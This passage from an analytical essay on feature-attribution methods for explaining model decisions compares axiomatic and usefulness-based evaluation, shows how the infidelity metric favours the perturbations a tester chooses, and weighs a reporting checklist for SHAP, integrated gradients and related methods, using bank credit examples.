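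A method that gives every feature a score of zero would have perfect reliability, and Sengupta and colleagues say that their index should be used alongside tests of correctness. The index can also penalise a correct attribution. For a rejected profile picture halfway between two acceptable ones, a tiny change in brightness can reverse the best advice, so a method that gives that advice must be unstable there.

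Their index also rests on its own axioms. Under one of them, when two features become copies of each other, the attribution left after deleting the second copy's score should match the attribution for a single combined feature. Suppose the combined feature scores 6 and a method gives each copy 3. Deleting one score leaves 3 instead of 6, so the index penalizes the method, even though symmetry and completeness require this split if the model treats the copies alike.

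### Definition or usefulness

These tests assume that an explanation should be judged by what people can do with it. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, contrast this with asserting what an explanation is. Their example is layer-wise relevance propagation, whose inventors define the explanation of an output as a sum with one term for each input feature, so a vector that fits the definition is an explanation. A pragmatist would ask whether it helps someone do something, such as locate an object in a picture or predict how the output will change.

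Their classification puts axiomatic methods on both sides. They count SHAP as a realist method, in a group that includes pragmatic approaches, because they regard it as built for a specific purpose and its comparison inputs come from the training data. They call integrated gradients postmodern because it explains an input only relative to a reference and is justified mainly by its formal properties. But SHAP's defenders also appeal to formal properties, and its scores are relative to the input measure, so the distinction between the two methods is slight.

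Mattioli and colleagues warn that judging a method by standards from a different school of thought may be meaningless. This is a fair objection to calling SHAP wrong for failing to describe local behaviour. However, once an applicant uses a SHAP score to decide whether to seek a higher income, one can check whether the score correctly indicated that a higher income would help, whatever SHAP's inventors believed about explanations.

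Usefulness also needs a definition. A bank might consider an explanation useful because it reduces complaints, and participants in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues might have called one useful because it made them more confident. Bilodeau and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by choosing tasks for which the model's behaviour determines the right answer.

### The axiomatic reply

A defender of axioms can point out that test results depend on the metric and the data, while completeness holds for every model in its class. A bank that updates its model every month can't repeat a study with 37 people each time, but it doesn't need to check again that integrated gradients is complete. The metrics also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of several popular metrics in which one metric's highest-ranked method was often another's lowest.

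Choosing a metric can even amount to choosing the attribution. Sarpong and Commey describe a standard metric called *infidelity*, which subtracts random amounts I from the features and compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change. With one feature, the score with the smallest mean squared error is

φ = E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[I²],

where E is the average over the random amounts. Take f(x) = x² at x = 1. If I is always 1, so that the feature always drops to zero, the best score is 1, as completeness requires with a zero baseline. If I is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the best score is 2, which is the derivative. The metric favours whichever answer matches the perturbations that the tester chose.

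This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a benchmark as neutral, but it is weaker against Bilodeau and colleagues. Their guarantee for direct querying is also a theorem, and it holds for every model within the limit on steepness. Unlike the usual axioms, it concerns the user's question. Completeness also holds for every model, but it guarantees only that the scores have the right total.

### What a reporting checklist can fix

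Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions and that researchers should state them. They propose a ten-item checklist built around five choices.

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | What route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
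| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network's layers? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

Reporting these choices would clear up many apparent disagreements. For example, two analysts using SHAP might give an applicant's neighbourhood scores of 0 and 0.4 because the first used the marginal version and the second used the conditional version. Other researchers could also repeat the calculation, and auditors could see whether a bank had changed its reference applicant from one year to the next.

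Sarpong and Commey go further and say that an attribution's dependence on the baseline counts as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that their result is the only correct one. This standard is too lenient, because a bank could meet it while openly using a reference applicant that makes its explanations useless.

The five choices describe how an analyst computed the scores, but not which question the reader wants answered or whether the scores can be used to answer it. In the example where debt scored −3 against one group of past applicants and +12 against another, a full report of both calculations would show the applicant why the scores differ, but the applicant still might not know whether to pay off some debt. The bank can check whether that would help by running the model again with a lower debt.
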